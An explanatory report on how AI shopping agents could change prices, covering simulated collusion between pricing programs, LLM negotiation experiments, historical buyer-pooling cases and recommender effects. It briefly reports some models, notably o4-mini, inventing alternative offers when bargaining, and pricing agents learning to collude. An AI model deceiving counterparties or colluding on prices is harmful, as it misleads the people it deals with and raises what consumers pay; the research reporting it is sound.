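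Someone who lets an AI agent choose a vacuum cleaner gives it some freedom to switch brands. The operator could then tell the agent to buy from whichever manufacturer offers the best terms. The operator's threat to switch manufacturers is probably most credible when users say little about what they want. In Moore and Moore's hairdryer test, for example, the agent usually judged that the Dyson suited a daily user better than the Shark, so moving the order to the Shark for a discount would have gone against that judgment.

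### A learning buyer against colluding sellers

An agent might also lower prices without negotiating, by changing how its purchases respond to price. In the conference slides *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, Calzolari (2026) simulates this with one AI buyer and two AI sellers.

The sellers come from an earlier experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They use Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of each action's reward in each situation, and gradually favors the best. Calvano and colleagues found that two such pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other temporarily punished it with price cuts, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

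Calzolari's buyer is also a Q-learning program. The amount it buys from each seller follows the equation

quantity = A − B × seller's price + C × rival's price

A sets how much the AI buyer buys overall, B how strongly it reacts to a seller's own price, and C how strongly it reacts to the rival's price. An ordinary buyer would use the values that match its real preferences, but the AI buyer can choose other values from a fixed list. This is risky because it has to buy the resulting quantities even if it doesn't want them.

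The buyer learned to exaggerate A and B, which made it appear to want more of both products and to care more about price than it really did. It mostly left C alone. Sellers then had more to gain from undercutting each other, since the cheaper one got a disproportionate share of the extra orders. They kept coordinating, but at lower prices, because they had to limit the temptation to undercut.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the buyer's real demand is 100 − 2 × seller's price + rival's price, and that both sellers charge $50 for a product that costs them $20. Each sells 50 units and earns $1,500. If one seller cuts its price to $45, it sells 60 units and still earns $1,500, so it gains nothing. Now suppose the buyer acts as if its demand were 130 − 2.6 × seller's price + rival's price. At $50 each seller still sells 50 units, but a seller that cuts its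 price to $45 now sells 63 and earns $1,575.

In Calzolari's simulation, total welfare (the buyer's surplus plus the sellers' profits) was 10.8% higher than with a buyer who used its real demand. Welfare's shortfall from the best possible outcome shrank from 18.76% to 9.99%. Most of the gain went to the buyer. The sellers sold more units at the lower prices, so their profits didn't fall.

The simulation makes strong assumptions. The agent knows the buyer's preferences perfectly, there are only two sellers, and the same three programs meet repeatedly. It also has only one buyer, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent acts for thousands of people. A shared agent that exaggerated demand would need to find users for the extra units, and some of those users might get things they didn't want at that price.

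The result also depends on the sellers colluding, because a buyer has much less to gain from exaggerating its demand when sellers already compete. Sellers may not collude if they use different software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language model that set prices tried to hold its price at 1.59, but a Q-learning rival kept changing its own. When the rival charged 1.51, the language model matched it, and the two never settled at a stable high price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) tested two other standard learning methods, and their prices went to the competitive level. The paper also proves that some learning methods of the same general type can reach very high prices, so collusion remains possible.

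Calzolari also simulated one AI buyer facing one AI seller, where both could misrepresent themselves. The two very often reached the largest possible joint gain, and when they did, the buyer got the larger share. But the buyer's share depended on which prices and quantities the simulation allowed, so this result is weak evidence that buyers' agents would usually get the larger share.

### Negotiating skill

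The worked example assumed an equal split, but a skilled negotiator may get more than half. Suppose there is no rival and a unit is worth $20 to the shopper and costs $5 to supply. A shopper whose agent gets 40% of the $15 gain pays $14, while one whose agent gets 70% pays $9.50. This $4.50 difference is twice the difference between the lone shopper's $15 and the group of ten's $12.75. Even an agent with a single user can be a skilled negotiator, so this saving doesn't require pooling.

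The 40% and 70% are averages measured in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), an experiment with 9,840 negotiations between AI agents. The buyer and seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains from trade with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

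This doesn't make Qwen the best shopping agent, because the seller was also Qwen, which bargains poorly in that role. Against other companies' models, Qwen's strongest version kept 27% of the gains as a seller. Google's strongest model got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. A user's price may therefore depend as much on the seller's choice of AI company as on the user's.

More capable models made fewer harmful deals. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. Liang and Xu gave the agents no outside checks, so a real system that verified each deal before signing could prevent many of these losses.

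The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each agent accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. A negotiator who loses little by waiting can refuse a poor offer, and an operator could tell its agent to negotiate this way even for an impatient user. But in the experiment, both sides knew each other's assigned patience. A real seller would have to decide whether to believe that the agent was willing to wait, and a user whose vacuum cleaner has just broken may not want to wait for the discount.

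In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each got a $100 budget and a Claude agent that traded real belongings for them without checking back. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model saved buyers roughly 12%.

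Participants mostly didn't notice the difference between models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices, while patience had a large effect in Liang and Xu's experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Liang and Xu changed how much each agent lost from delay, whereas Anthropic's participants mostly changed their agents' manner.

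A better buyer's agent may not help much if the seller's agent is good. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, cars and houses. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts were only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. Agents with larger budgets also settled sooner and got smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest price, so telling an agent the most you would pay can cost you money. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

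An agent with many users could become more skilled by learning from their deals. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?* that the experience of millions of transactions could give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". Someone who buys a house once a decade would benefit from knowing what thousands of similar sellers had accepted.

But agents don't always use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this and mentioned it early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. A record of past deals might still help an agent choose a better opening offer, though the experiment didn't test that.

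Agents can also bluff. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, especially o4-mini, made up alternative offers. This might work on one seller for a while, but a shared agent deals with the same sellers repeatedly. If they catch it inventing offers, they may stop believing it even when an offer is real, and all its users would lose leverage.

Bargaining skill also doesn't seem to make up for the lack of another seller. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), every model did worse as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly. Larger models did not consistently do better, although larger versions of Qwen got better deals in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

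### When buyer power does harm

Economists call buyer power countervailing when it offsets a seller's power to charge more than the competitive price. In Calzolari's simulation, the buyer pushed prices down and bought more, so the market worked better. Buyer power can also lower prices by reducing trade, which is the harm of monopsony.

Suppose ten small farms can each supply one crate of fruit, at costs from $1 to $10, and all receive the same market price. Ten shoppers each value a crate at $12. If all ten buy, the price has to be $10 to cover the highest-cost farm's costs, and the shoppers' total surplus is $20. An agent that controlled all the orders could choose to buy only six crates. The price would fall to $6 and the shoppers' surplus would rise to $36, but four shoppers would get no fruit. The farms would lose $30 in profit while the shoppers gained $16, for a net loss of $14.

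An agent can lower prices by buying less only if it controls a large share of purchases, each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, and every seller gets the same price per unit. It also has to leave some of its users without a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make. If the agent and the sellers negotiate quantity and payment together, they can share the gain from every such unit, so the agent has no reason to buy less. An operator that earns a commission on every order has a reason to place more orders.

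Buyer power can also discourage sellers from improving their products. Suppose a seller could spend $15 to raise the value of ten units from $20 to $22 each. If it can charge shoppers the full value, it earns an extra $20 and makes a $5 profit on the improvement. If agents bargain and get half of the gain, it earns only $10 more and loses $5. This happens when the seller has to pay for the improvement before negotiating and cannot get buyers to share the cost in advance.

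In this example the harm comes from bargaining, and a larger group doesn't make it worse as long as the split stays equal. For some investments, a larger group helps. In the example with costs from $1 to $10, suppose the seller could cut the cost of the tenth unit from $10 to $9. Ten shoppers buying separately would each bargain over that unit, so each would pay 50 cents less. The seller would save $1 but lose $5 in revenue, so it would not make the cut. A single group of ten would get only 50 cents off its whole order, so the seller would gain 50 cents from the cut.

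The prospect of a large order may also attract new sellers. Jeon and Menicucci find that when sellers have rising costs, a rival is more likely to enter the market if buyers form a group. But if the rival does enter, the buyers do worse as a group than they would have separately, so they may choose not to form one.

People outside the group often pay the same as before, because a seller that could profitably charge them more would usually be doing so already. In the worked example, when five shoppers form a group, the five who stay out still pay $15 each, since each of them bargains over the last unit as before. In Jeon and Menicucci's example with three buyers, a group of two also leaves the third unaffected.

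The seller may have to charge buyers outside the group more if the group's discount leaves it unable to cover its fixed costs. When the group of five forms, the seller's income above production costs falls from $95 to $90. If rent and equipment cost $92, the seller will eventually close unless someone pays $2 more. The buyers outside the group might agree to pay it, since they would otherwise lose the product.

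Outsiders can also pay more if the most price-sensitive shoppers join the agent. Suppose a vacuum cleaner costs a store $150 to make, and six shoppers would pay up to $200 for it and four others up to $250. If the store has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $200, which brings in a profit of $500. If the six then join an agent that negotiates a private price of $180, the store can raise its public price to $250 and earn $580. The four outsiders then pay $50 more. This can happen only if the store can keep the private price from the outsiders and they have no rival store to go to.

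## What happened when buyers pooled their purchases before AI agents?

Buyers who pooled their purchases generally paid less if their intermediary controlled their bids or could take their business to another seller. If it had neither power, they paid about the same as everyone else, even when it represented many buyers. The closest earlier case to a shared shopping agent is advertising, where buyers already let software make millions of purchases for them, though the match isn't exact.

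### Advertisers who share an agency

When someone searches Google for "running shoes", Google auctions the ad slots on the results page. Many advertisers hire a marketing agency to bid for them, and most large agencies belong to one of seven networks, such as WPP and Omnicom, which use centralized bidding software. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) studied how Google's revenue changes as these networks grow. Intermediaries took part in about 75% of the slot sales in the study's data. Advertisers had few alternatives to Google, which earned 75% to 80% of US search advertising revenue.

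Suppose three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 for one slot, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If each has its own agency, the winner pays $3. If the top two share an agency, the agency can hold back the $3 bid, and the same advertiser wins for $1. The second advertiser would have lost anyway, so the agency has saved one client $2 without making the other worse off.

An agency can also keep its clients from bidding against each other. Two hotel chains that bid on searches for each other's names might both save money by stopping. For other searches, the agency can alternate between clients by ZIP code and 15-minute period, so that both still reach similar people.

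To measure the effect, Decarolis and Rovigatti combined a directory of about 6,000 large US advertisers and their agencies with data on nearly 40 million keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. A keyword is the phrase that someone types into Google. The data include the advertisers that appeared for each keyword and the average price per click, but not the individual bids.

The researchers first had to group keywords into markets. They used a program trained on web text to recognize words with similar meanings, so it could match "red car" with "automobile" even though the phrases share no words. They then split each group according to which advertisers bid on which keywords. The average market had 37 keywords and four advertisers. Online workers who checked the results judged 80% to 90% of keywords to be in the right group in every industry except a catch-all category.

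Comparing markets with more and less concentrated agencies could mislead. A sudden fashion for electric scooters, for example, might raise ad prices and also send every scooter company to the same specialist agency. Comparing advertisers before and after they hire an agency has a similar problem. The advertisers' average price per click fell from about $4 to $3, but some may have hired the agency because they had been bidding too much.

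Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore studied the 21 times that networks bought agencies in the period. A network might buy an agency because the agency's founder is retiring, but probably not because of ad prices in one small market. The purchase directly raises concentration only in markets where both already have clients. If the network has 35% of a market's clicks and the agency has 3.5%, the concentration index rises by 2 × 0.35 × 0.035, or 0.0245.

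That equals the average rise in the markets these purchases affected. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimate that this rise cut Google's revenue in those markets by 11.3%, but the estimate is uncertain, with a wide range of about 6% to 17%.

The estimates imply that the average price per click fell by about 3%, much less than the 11% fall in Google's revenue. The number of searches and keywords may also have fallen, but those estimates are too noisy to tell. Advertisers may not have kept all of what Google lost, because agencies charge fees. In display advertising, a related business, those fees come to about 17% of spending.

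After a purchase, advertisers bid less often on their rivals' brand names, which suggests that agencies did keep their clients apart. But industry experts offered another explanation. A larger agency can pool its clients' data to improve their ads, and Google charges less per click for ads with a higher quality score.

### How Google could respond

The 11% is a short-run estimate, and Google has several ways to win back the revenue. In May 2017 it introduced higher minimum prices that vary by keyword. In the example with three bidders, a minimum of $2 would recover $1 of the $2 that Google lost. It would also shut out the advertiser who bids $1, even from auctions that nobody else enters. Google has also reduced the number of ad slots, which makes advertisers compete harder for those that remain.

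Google also offers automated bidding tools. An advertiser who uses them may no longer need an agency, and an agency can't restrain bids it doesn't handle. But the advertiser then relies on Google's software to decide how much to offer Google. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The rise of advertising giants in the attention economy* (2021), Decarolis warned that platforms could use such tools to keep their monopoly power.

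A shopping agent could hold back bids only where its users compete with each other, such as when two of them want the same secondhand watch at an auction. Two people who buy the same vacuum cleaner at a posted price aren't bidding against each other. Google's ad auctions are also unusually sensitive to coordination, because when one bidder drops out, the others usually lower their bids. In one of Decarolis and Rovigatti's numerical examples, a merger that raises the concentration index by only 0.0033 cuts revenue by 18%. Their 11% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what shopping agents could save on ordinary goods.

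### Size and the ability to refuse

Pharmacy chains buy drugs in huge quantities, but they can't easily refuse to stock a particular drug, because their pharmacists have to fill the prescriptions patients bring in. A hospital can leave a drug off the list its doctors prescribe from. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) uses this difference to compare the value of a buyer's size with the value of being able to buy a different drug. Its data cover almost all prescription antibiotics sold in the United States from January 1992 to August 1996. The prices are those that buyers and manufacturers agreed on, not list prices.

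| Type of antibiotic | Could a pharmacy switch supplier? | Chains' price compared with independent pharmacies' | Hospitals' price compared with pharmacies' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name, on patent | No | No clear difference | −8% |
| Brand-name, with generic rivals | A little, in some states | −0.3% | −33% |
| Generic, one manufacturer | A little, in some states | −1.7% | −15% |
| Generic, several manufacturers | Yes | No clear difference | −15% |

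(These are differences in logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages when they are small. The 33% corresponds to an ordinary discount of about 28%.)

Chains got no discount on patented drugs and only tiny discounts where they had some choice. The buyers varied widely in size, from independent pharmacies, which had at most three stores, to the largest chain, which had more than 6,200 by the time Ellison and Snyder published. The result fits the bargaining model, in which size makes no difference if each extra unit costs the seller the same. Where several companies made the same generic, competition may already have pushed the price close to cost, leaving little room for a big buyer to get a discount.

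Hospitals paid less than pharmacies for every type of drug, although the largest hospital chain had only about 170 hospitals. The discount was largest on brand-name drugs that had generic rivals, and a hospital could drop these brand-name drugs while a pharmacy often could not. The data leave out secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely to receive than pharmacies, so hospitals' true discounts may have been larger.

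Hospitals paid 15% less than pharmacies even for generics made by several companies. This is harder to explain, because pharmacies could switch between those manufacturers too. Ellison and Snyder suggest that pharmacies avoid changing the look of a regular customer's pills, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. Something other than the ability to switch may therefore also account for some of the hospitals' advantage on other drugs.

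Drug manufacturers did care whether a buyer could switch drugs. In the 1990s, pharmacies sued manufacturers over their discounts to health maintenance organizations, which can also restrict what their doctors prescribe. Some of the parties settled for $350 million, and the manufacturers promised equal discounts to retailers that could shift sales from one drug to another. Ellison and Snyder also point to a British inquiry into groceries, which found that large supermarkets got discounts on store-brand goods, whose suppliers they could easily change, but not on suppliers' own brands.

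A shopper who asks an agent for a particular Dyson has already settled on the product, like a patient with a prescription. The agent can look for a cheaper store, but it can't threaten to buy another brand instead.

### Insurers and hospitals

Health insurers buy hospital care for their members, and the largest insurers don't necessarily get the largest discounts. *Insurer‐hospital bargaining* (Sorensen, 2003) studied discounts in Connecticut from 1995 to 1998, after the state deregulated its hospitals. Larger insurers got only slightly better discounts, and an insurer's ability to send patients to hospitals that had agreed to a discount mattered much more.

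Size may have mattered more in Massachusetts. The Incidental Economist's *Managed care and hospital bargaining* describes a study of hospital prices there from 1994 to 2000, which found that plans with many members got volume discounts. Plans that were better at directing patients got larger discounts, which could be added to the volume discounts.

*Mergers When Prices are Negotiated* (Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town, 2013) shows how an insurer can influence where patients go without forbidding them anything. If patients must pay a percentage of the bill, they have a reason to choose a cheaper hospital. A shopping agent could perhaps do something similar by giving users part of any discount if they accept a different brand.

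An insurer's threat to drop a hospital is weaker if patients keep going there after negotiations fail. In the market that Prager and Tilipman studied, hospitals without a contract provided 10% of the hospital care for insurers with incomplete networks, at prices 55% above contracted prices. A hospital that expects this income has less to lose if negotiations fail. An AI agent would have the same problem if its users often ignored its recommendation and bought their favorite brand.

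### Households that switch energy supplier together

In a collective switch, an organizer negotiates an energy tariff for a group of households, and each household can accept or ignore it. Ofgem (2019), Britain's energy regulator, reports on five randomized trials with customers who had been on their supplier's default tariff for at least three years. Default tariffs usually cost more than the alternatives, but around half of British customers were on one.

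Ofgem had the price comparison service Energyhelpline hold an auction in which suppliers bid to offer an exclusive tariff. Customers received three letters, which included an estimate of their personal savings. They could then switch by phone or online without looking up their current tariff or energy use.

The table shows the share of customers who switched in the three main trials. For the first trial, it includes only customers whose letters came from their own supplier. Among those whose letters came from Ofgem, just 15% switched.

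| Trial | Letters offering an exclusive tariff | Similar letters without one | No letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2018 | 26.9% | Not tested | 2.6% |
| October–December 2018 | 24% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| January–March 2019 | 29.5% | 24.5% | 4.5% |

The letters without an exclusive tariff told customers how much they could save with the cheapest tariff Energyhelpline offered. They produced 68% as much extra switching as the exclusive offer in the second trial and 80% as much in the third. Most of the effect therefore came from making it easy to switch rather than from negotiating a deal for the group.

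According to Ofgem's *Active Choice Collective Switch* (2018), people who switched in the first trial saved an average of £298 a year. Those who took the exclusive tariff saved £261, while those who chose another supplier's tariff through Energyhelpline saved £352. Some of this gap could be because households that use more energy have more to gain from comparing offers. But in most of the trials the exclusive tariff wasn't the cheapest on the market, so the main benefit was leaving the default tariff.

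One likely reason is that suppliers were bidding for customers who had not committed to switch. Ofgem's first trial sent letters to 50,000 people. About 22% switched, and about half of those took the exclusive tariff, which gave the winning supplier roughly 5,600 customers. A supplier has less reason to cut its price for 5,600 customers than for 50,000, and it couldn't know in advance how many it would get.

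Energyhelpline also couldn't steer customers to just any supplier. In one of the smaller trials, a small or medium-sized company offered the exclusive tariff, and only 26% of the people who switched chose it. In the second and third trials, where the supplier was better known, 70% and 68% of those who switched chose the exclusive tariff.

### Towns that buy electricity for their residents

Illinois lets towns choose an electricity supplier for their residents. The town must first hold a referendum asking voters whether it may arrange electricity for all households and small businesses "who have not opted out". A supplier that wins the contract can therefore expect many more customers than one that needs each household to sign up.

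Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020), in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, studied more than 250 Illinois communities where the policy led to large, lasting price changes. They estimated a price elasticity of 0.09 in the first six months and 0.27 two years later, so a 10% price cut would raise electricity use by about 0.9% at first and 2.7% after two years. A supplier that gives a town a discount therefore can't expect to recover much of the lost revenue by selling more electricity to the same homes.

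Deryugina and colleagues studied how households respond to prices, not why the towns' prices changed. A town might get a better rate because it buys for thousands of homes, or because the utility's standard rate is high that year. Their study is therefore weak evidence that pooling itself lowers prices.

A town's rate can also be a bad deal. The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, warns customers of the utility Ameren that there is a good chance their town's rate is higher than Ameren's. Customers of another utility, ComEd, are more likely to be paying ComEd's price or less. Residents who notice they are on an expensive town rate can return to their utility without an exit fee. Enrolling people by default lets the town bargain on behalf of more customers, but many of them may never check the price.

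### Switching, commitment and bypass

An intermediary's bargaining power depends on whether it can credibly threaten to switch sellers, whether its buyers have committed to its choice, and whether sellers can reach those buyers without it.

| Case | Could it credibly switch? | Had buyers committed? | Could sellers bypass it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad agencies | Only partly, since Google dominated search ads | Yes, the agency placed their bids | Yes, with Google's own bidding tools | Google's revenue fell about 11% |
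| Pharmacy chains buying patented drugs | No | Yes, the chain bought for its stores | They had no need to | No discount |
| Hospitals buying drugs | Yes, for most drugs | Mostly, since doctors prescribed from a list | Not easily | Prices 8% to 33% below pharmacies' |
| Health insurers | Yes, if they could direct patients | Partly | Partly, by treating patients without a contract | Bigger discounts for insurers that could direct patients |
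| Collective energy switching | Yes, through an auction | No | Yes, by offering customers other tariffs | Exclusive tariff usually not the cheapest |
| Illinois towns | Yes | By default, but residents could leave | Partly, since residents could return to the utility | Large price changes, but their cause is unclear |

The pharmacy chains controlled all their stores' purchases, but this didn't help without a rival drug to buy. Energyhelpline could choose between rival suppliers, but its customers hadn't promised to buy. Hospitals had both rival suppliers and committed purchases, and they got clear discounts. Ad agencies didn't need a rival seller, because they could lower prices on Google by weakening the competition between their own clients.

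Shopping agents that only recommend products are in much the same position as Energyhelpline. If an operator asks a manufacturer for a discount on 10,000 vacuum cleaners, the manufacturer will want to know how many users will buy one. The operator of an agent that chooses and pays can give a much firmer answer, at least for users who haven't asked for a particular brand.

Large retailers such as Walmart and Amazon can already bypass an outside agent with their own shopping assistants. Like Google's bidding tools, these assistants offer buyers automation without an independent intermediary that could bargain for them. A vacuum cleaner manufacturer that sells mainly through other companies' stores would find it harder to bypass an outside agent, so a shared agent may gain leverage over manufacturers before it gains much over the largest retailers.

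## Can a shared agent raise prices even when it serves its users faithfully?

An AI agent can raise prices even when it always recommends the right product. If it finds each user a vacuum cleaner that suits them better, users have less reason to switch when the price goes up, so manufacturers can charge more. An agent that quickly moves orders to cheaper offers has the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much weight the agent gives to price and how different the products are.

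### From a better match to a higher price

Suppose two vacuum cleaners sell for $200 each, and a shopper can't tell which would suit them better. If either became even $5 cheaper, they would buy that one. Then an agent tells them that one is much better at picking up dog hair, which makes it worth $40 more to them. Its manufacturer can now charge up to $40 more than its rival before this shopper switches. The advice is correct, and at the old price the shopper gains from it. But if thousands of shoppers get equally good advice, both manufacturers will lose fewer customers by raising prices than they used to.

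The elasticity determines how far prices rise. A seller that wants the highest profit sets

price = cost ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)

where the cost is that of supplying one more unit. At this price, a small increase gains the seller as much as it loses. Take a product that costs $10 to supply and sells for $12.50 to 1,000 buyers. Raising the price by 1% brings in about 12.5 cents more from each buyer, or $125 in all. If the elasticity is 5, the rise also drives away 50 buyers who were each worth $2.50 in profit, which costs the seller $125. If better matching cuts the elasticity to 4, only 40 buyers leave, and the seller loses just $100. It therefore keeps raising the price until the gain and the loss balance again, at $13.33.

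An agent that makes buyers more willing to switch lowers the price. If the elasticity rises from 8 to 11, the price falls from $11.43 to $11.00. Changes in elasticity affect the price most where competition is already weak. For example, a fall in elasticity from 3 to 2 would raise the price from $15 to $20.

### A simulated market with a truthful recommender

*Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which buyers with similar tastes tend to like the same products. Buyers have to inspect a product to learn its price and how much they like it, and each inspection takes effort. Without a recommender, they inspect products at random until they find one that is good enough. With one, each buyer first sees a single personal recommendation and either buys that product or starts searching.

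The recommender predicts what a buyer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. It has ratings for only about 1.2% of all combinations of buyer and product, much as a real streaming service might. It always recommends the product it expects the buyer to like best, and it ignores prices. The researchers then calculated what sellers would charge with and without it:

| Change caused by the recommender | Buyers disagree about which product is best | In between | Buyers agree about which product is best |
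|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | +100% | +215% | +153% |
| Buyers' surplus if prices stay the same | +1.2% | +2.7% | +5.8% |
| Average price after sellers respond | +15.1% | +9.1% | +7.1% |

Prices rose partly because the buyers who reach a product through a recommendation like it more and will pay more for it. A seller also has less to gain from a price cut, since buyers the recommender sent elsewhere may never look at the seller's product. Sales became more concentrated because the recommender favored products with broad appeal, mainly due to errors in its predictions. Training it on purchases it had influenced made little difference.

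Versions of this research give different impressions of whether buyers gain overall. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) concluded that they probably do. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) reported gains of up to 6% from better choices and less searching, and price rises of up to 16%. In the 2025 version, higher prices cancel most of the gain and can leave buyers worse off.

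The type of market explains much of the difference. In the 2025 results, the biggest gain from matching (6%) and the biggest price rise (16%) occur in opposite kinds of market, so they should not be compared directly. Buyers are most likely to lose where they disagree about which product is best, because prices rise by 15% there while better matches add only 1.2% to their surplus. The price rises are also percentages of the price, while the gains are percentages of buyers' surplus. If a buyer values a product at $300 and pays $60, a 7% price rise takes $4.20, while a 5.8% gain in surplus is worth about $14. After prices responded, buyers lost at most about 1% of their surplus or gained at most about 4%, depending on the type of market, the number of products and the effort of searching.

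Giving the recommender more data raised prices further. Buyers gained at first as their matches improved, but beyond a certain point the higher prices cost them more than the extra accuracy was worth. This could matter for an agent that has learned from millions of users. When Calvano and colleagues made the recommender suggest the same products to everyone, prices fell, but the matches became so much worse that buyers were worse off overall.

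### Why users don't opt out

People can have good reason to use a shared agent even if its effect on prices leaves all of them worse off. Suppose a shopper who searches alone finds a vacuum cleaner worth $250 to them, while the agent finds one worth $260. Vacuum cleaners cost $200 if most people shop alone and $212 if most use the agent.

| One shopper's surplus | Most people shop alone | Most people use the agent |
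|---|---|---|
| Shops alone | $50 | $38 |
| Uses the agent | $60 | $48 |

The shopper is $10 better off with the agent whatever everyone else does, because one person's choice doesn't change the price. But when most people use it, its users end up with $48, compared with $50 if nobody used it. People who never use the agent lose the most, since they pay the higher price without getting the better match. If the price had risen by only $8, the users would have been $2 better off than if nobody used the agent.

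A survey that asks users whether the agent helps them would therefore miss the problem. An experiment that gives the agent to a few shoppers at random would also miss it, because sellers wouldn't change their prices for so few people.

### Amazon's recommendations and lower prices

Amazon's product pages are an example of recommendations that lower prices. Several merchants often sell the same item, such as one model of shoe in one size and color, and Amazon assigns the main purchase button to one merchant's offer. Lee and Musolff (2023), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, studied this choice for 50,486 products between August 2018 and March 2020. They estimate that 34% of shoppers consider only the offer behind the button, while the rest compare all offers.

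Amazon's choice was very sensitive to price, with an elasticity of about 20. Offers priced more than 5% above the cheapest almost never got the button. Taking an extra day to ship also hurt a merchant's chances, about as much as a 4.6% higher price, and the cheapest offer got the button only 42% of the time. But a merchant that raised its price still risked losing a third of its potential customers at once, even though those shoppers weren't comparing prices themselves. This raised the average elasticity of demand from about 8 to 11.

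To estimate the effect on prices, Lee and Musolff compared Amazon's system with one in which the 34% of shoppers who see only one offer are shown one picked at random. Amazon's system lowered the price of the cheapest offer by an average of 28% of the manufacturer's list price. The markup formula implies a fall of only about 4% when the elasticity goes from 8 to 11, but it leaves out how weak competition would be under random recommendations, because a merchant could charge a high price and still get its share of those shoppers.

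Stronger competition also kept some merchants away. Lee and Musolff estimate that each product had 4.4 fewer sellers than it would have had with random recommendations, on pages that averaged about ten sellers. The missing merchants tended to have high costs, and even after accounting for their absence, the cheapest offer was lower by 25% of the list price. Shoppers lost little variety, because these merchants would have sold the same product as everyone else.

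The result does not extend to Amazon's search results, which rank different products. *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation* (Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff, 2026) estimates that these results cost captive buyers 63% of the surplus they could have had, partly because sellers can charge too much.

### What decides whether prices rise or fall

Amazon's button rewards low prices and compares identical products, so it can't make buyers more attached to one product by finding a better match. The simulated recommender ignores prices and compares different products. Because they differ in both ways, comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference matters.

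Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulated sellers of different products who set prices with learning software. Compared with displaying products at random, a recommender that chose what was best for buyers, taking price into account, lowered prices even though the products differed, while one that maximized the platform's revenue raised them. Showing more products sometimes left buyers worse off, because expensive products stayed on the list and their sellers had less reason to cut prices.

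An agent can also affect prices by changing how many products shoppers compare. If it makes products easier to inspect, shoppers can compare more of them, which usually lowers prices. But shoppers may compare fewer if the agent finds the right product immediately, and that can raise prices.

Real agents do respond to prices, but perhaps not enough to keep them low. In the mock store that Allouah and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4's demand for a product with an eighth of sales would have had a price elasticity of about 1.5 when the agent knew nothing about the shopper's tastes, and about 4.9 when the instructions called the shopper price sensitive. For a product that costs $10 to supply, the markup formula gives prices of $30 and $12.56. The first is probably too high for a real store, because the agent had to buy one of eight products, and newer models may behave differently. But the gap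 suggests that an operator's default instructions could have a large effect on prices. A single user who asks for low prices may get a cheaper product, but sellers will cut their prices only if many users ask, or if the operator makes that request the default.

An agent could push prices lower still by refusing some purchases that are worth making. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023) shows that buyers can do better than buying whenever a product is worth more than its price, because that rule gives the seller too little reason to charge less. Suppose a vacuum cleaner costs $100 to make, and five shoppers value it at $120, $140, $160, $180 and $200. If their agent buys whenever the value is at least the price, the manufacturer does best by charging $160. Three shoppers buy, with a total surplus of $60. If the agent refuses to pay more than $105, and the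 manufacturer knows it, the manufacturer does best by charging $105. All five shoppers buy, with a total surplus of $275.

This strict limit works only if the agent knows the manufacturer's cost. If the true cost is $110, nobody gets a vacuum cleaner. For unknown costs, Ichihashi and Smolin propose a rule that becomes stricter as the price rises, so that a high-cost seller can still make some sales. The rule also recommends some cheap products worth slightly less than their price, to reward the seller for charging little. The seller has to believe that the agent will stick to its rule, even if that means refusing a $160 machine to a user who values it at $200 and could reasonably object.

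Amazon already does something like this by sometimes removing the purchase button when every offer for a product is expensive. Lee and Musolff found that once the cheapest offer exceeded the list price, each further 1% above it raised the chance of removal by about half a percentage point.

### Advice compared with delegation

Whether an agent advises its user or chooses for them can also change prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, a theoretical paper by Guo, Xu and Zhang (November 2026), models a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform normally sells two of them, and an AI system can find the third elsewhere. Under assistance, the AI shows each shopper the two best products for them, and the shopper chooses. Under delegation, the AI selects the best one and the shopper only approves the purchase.

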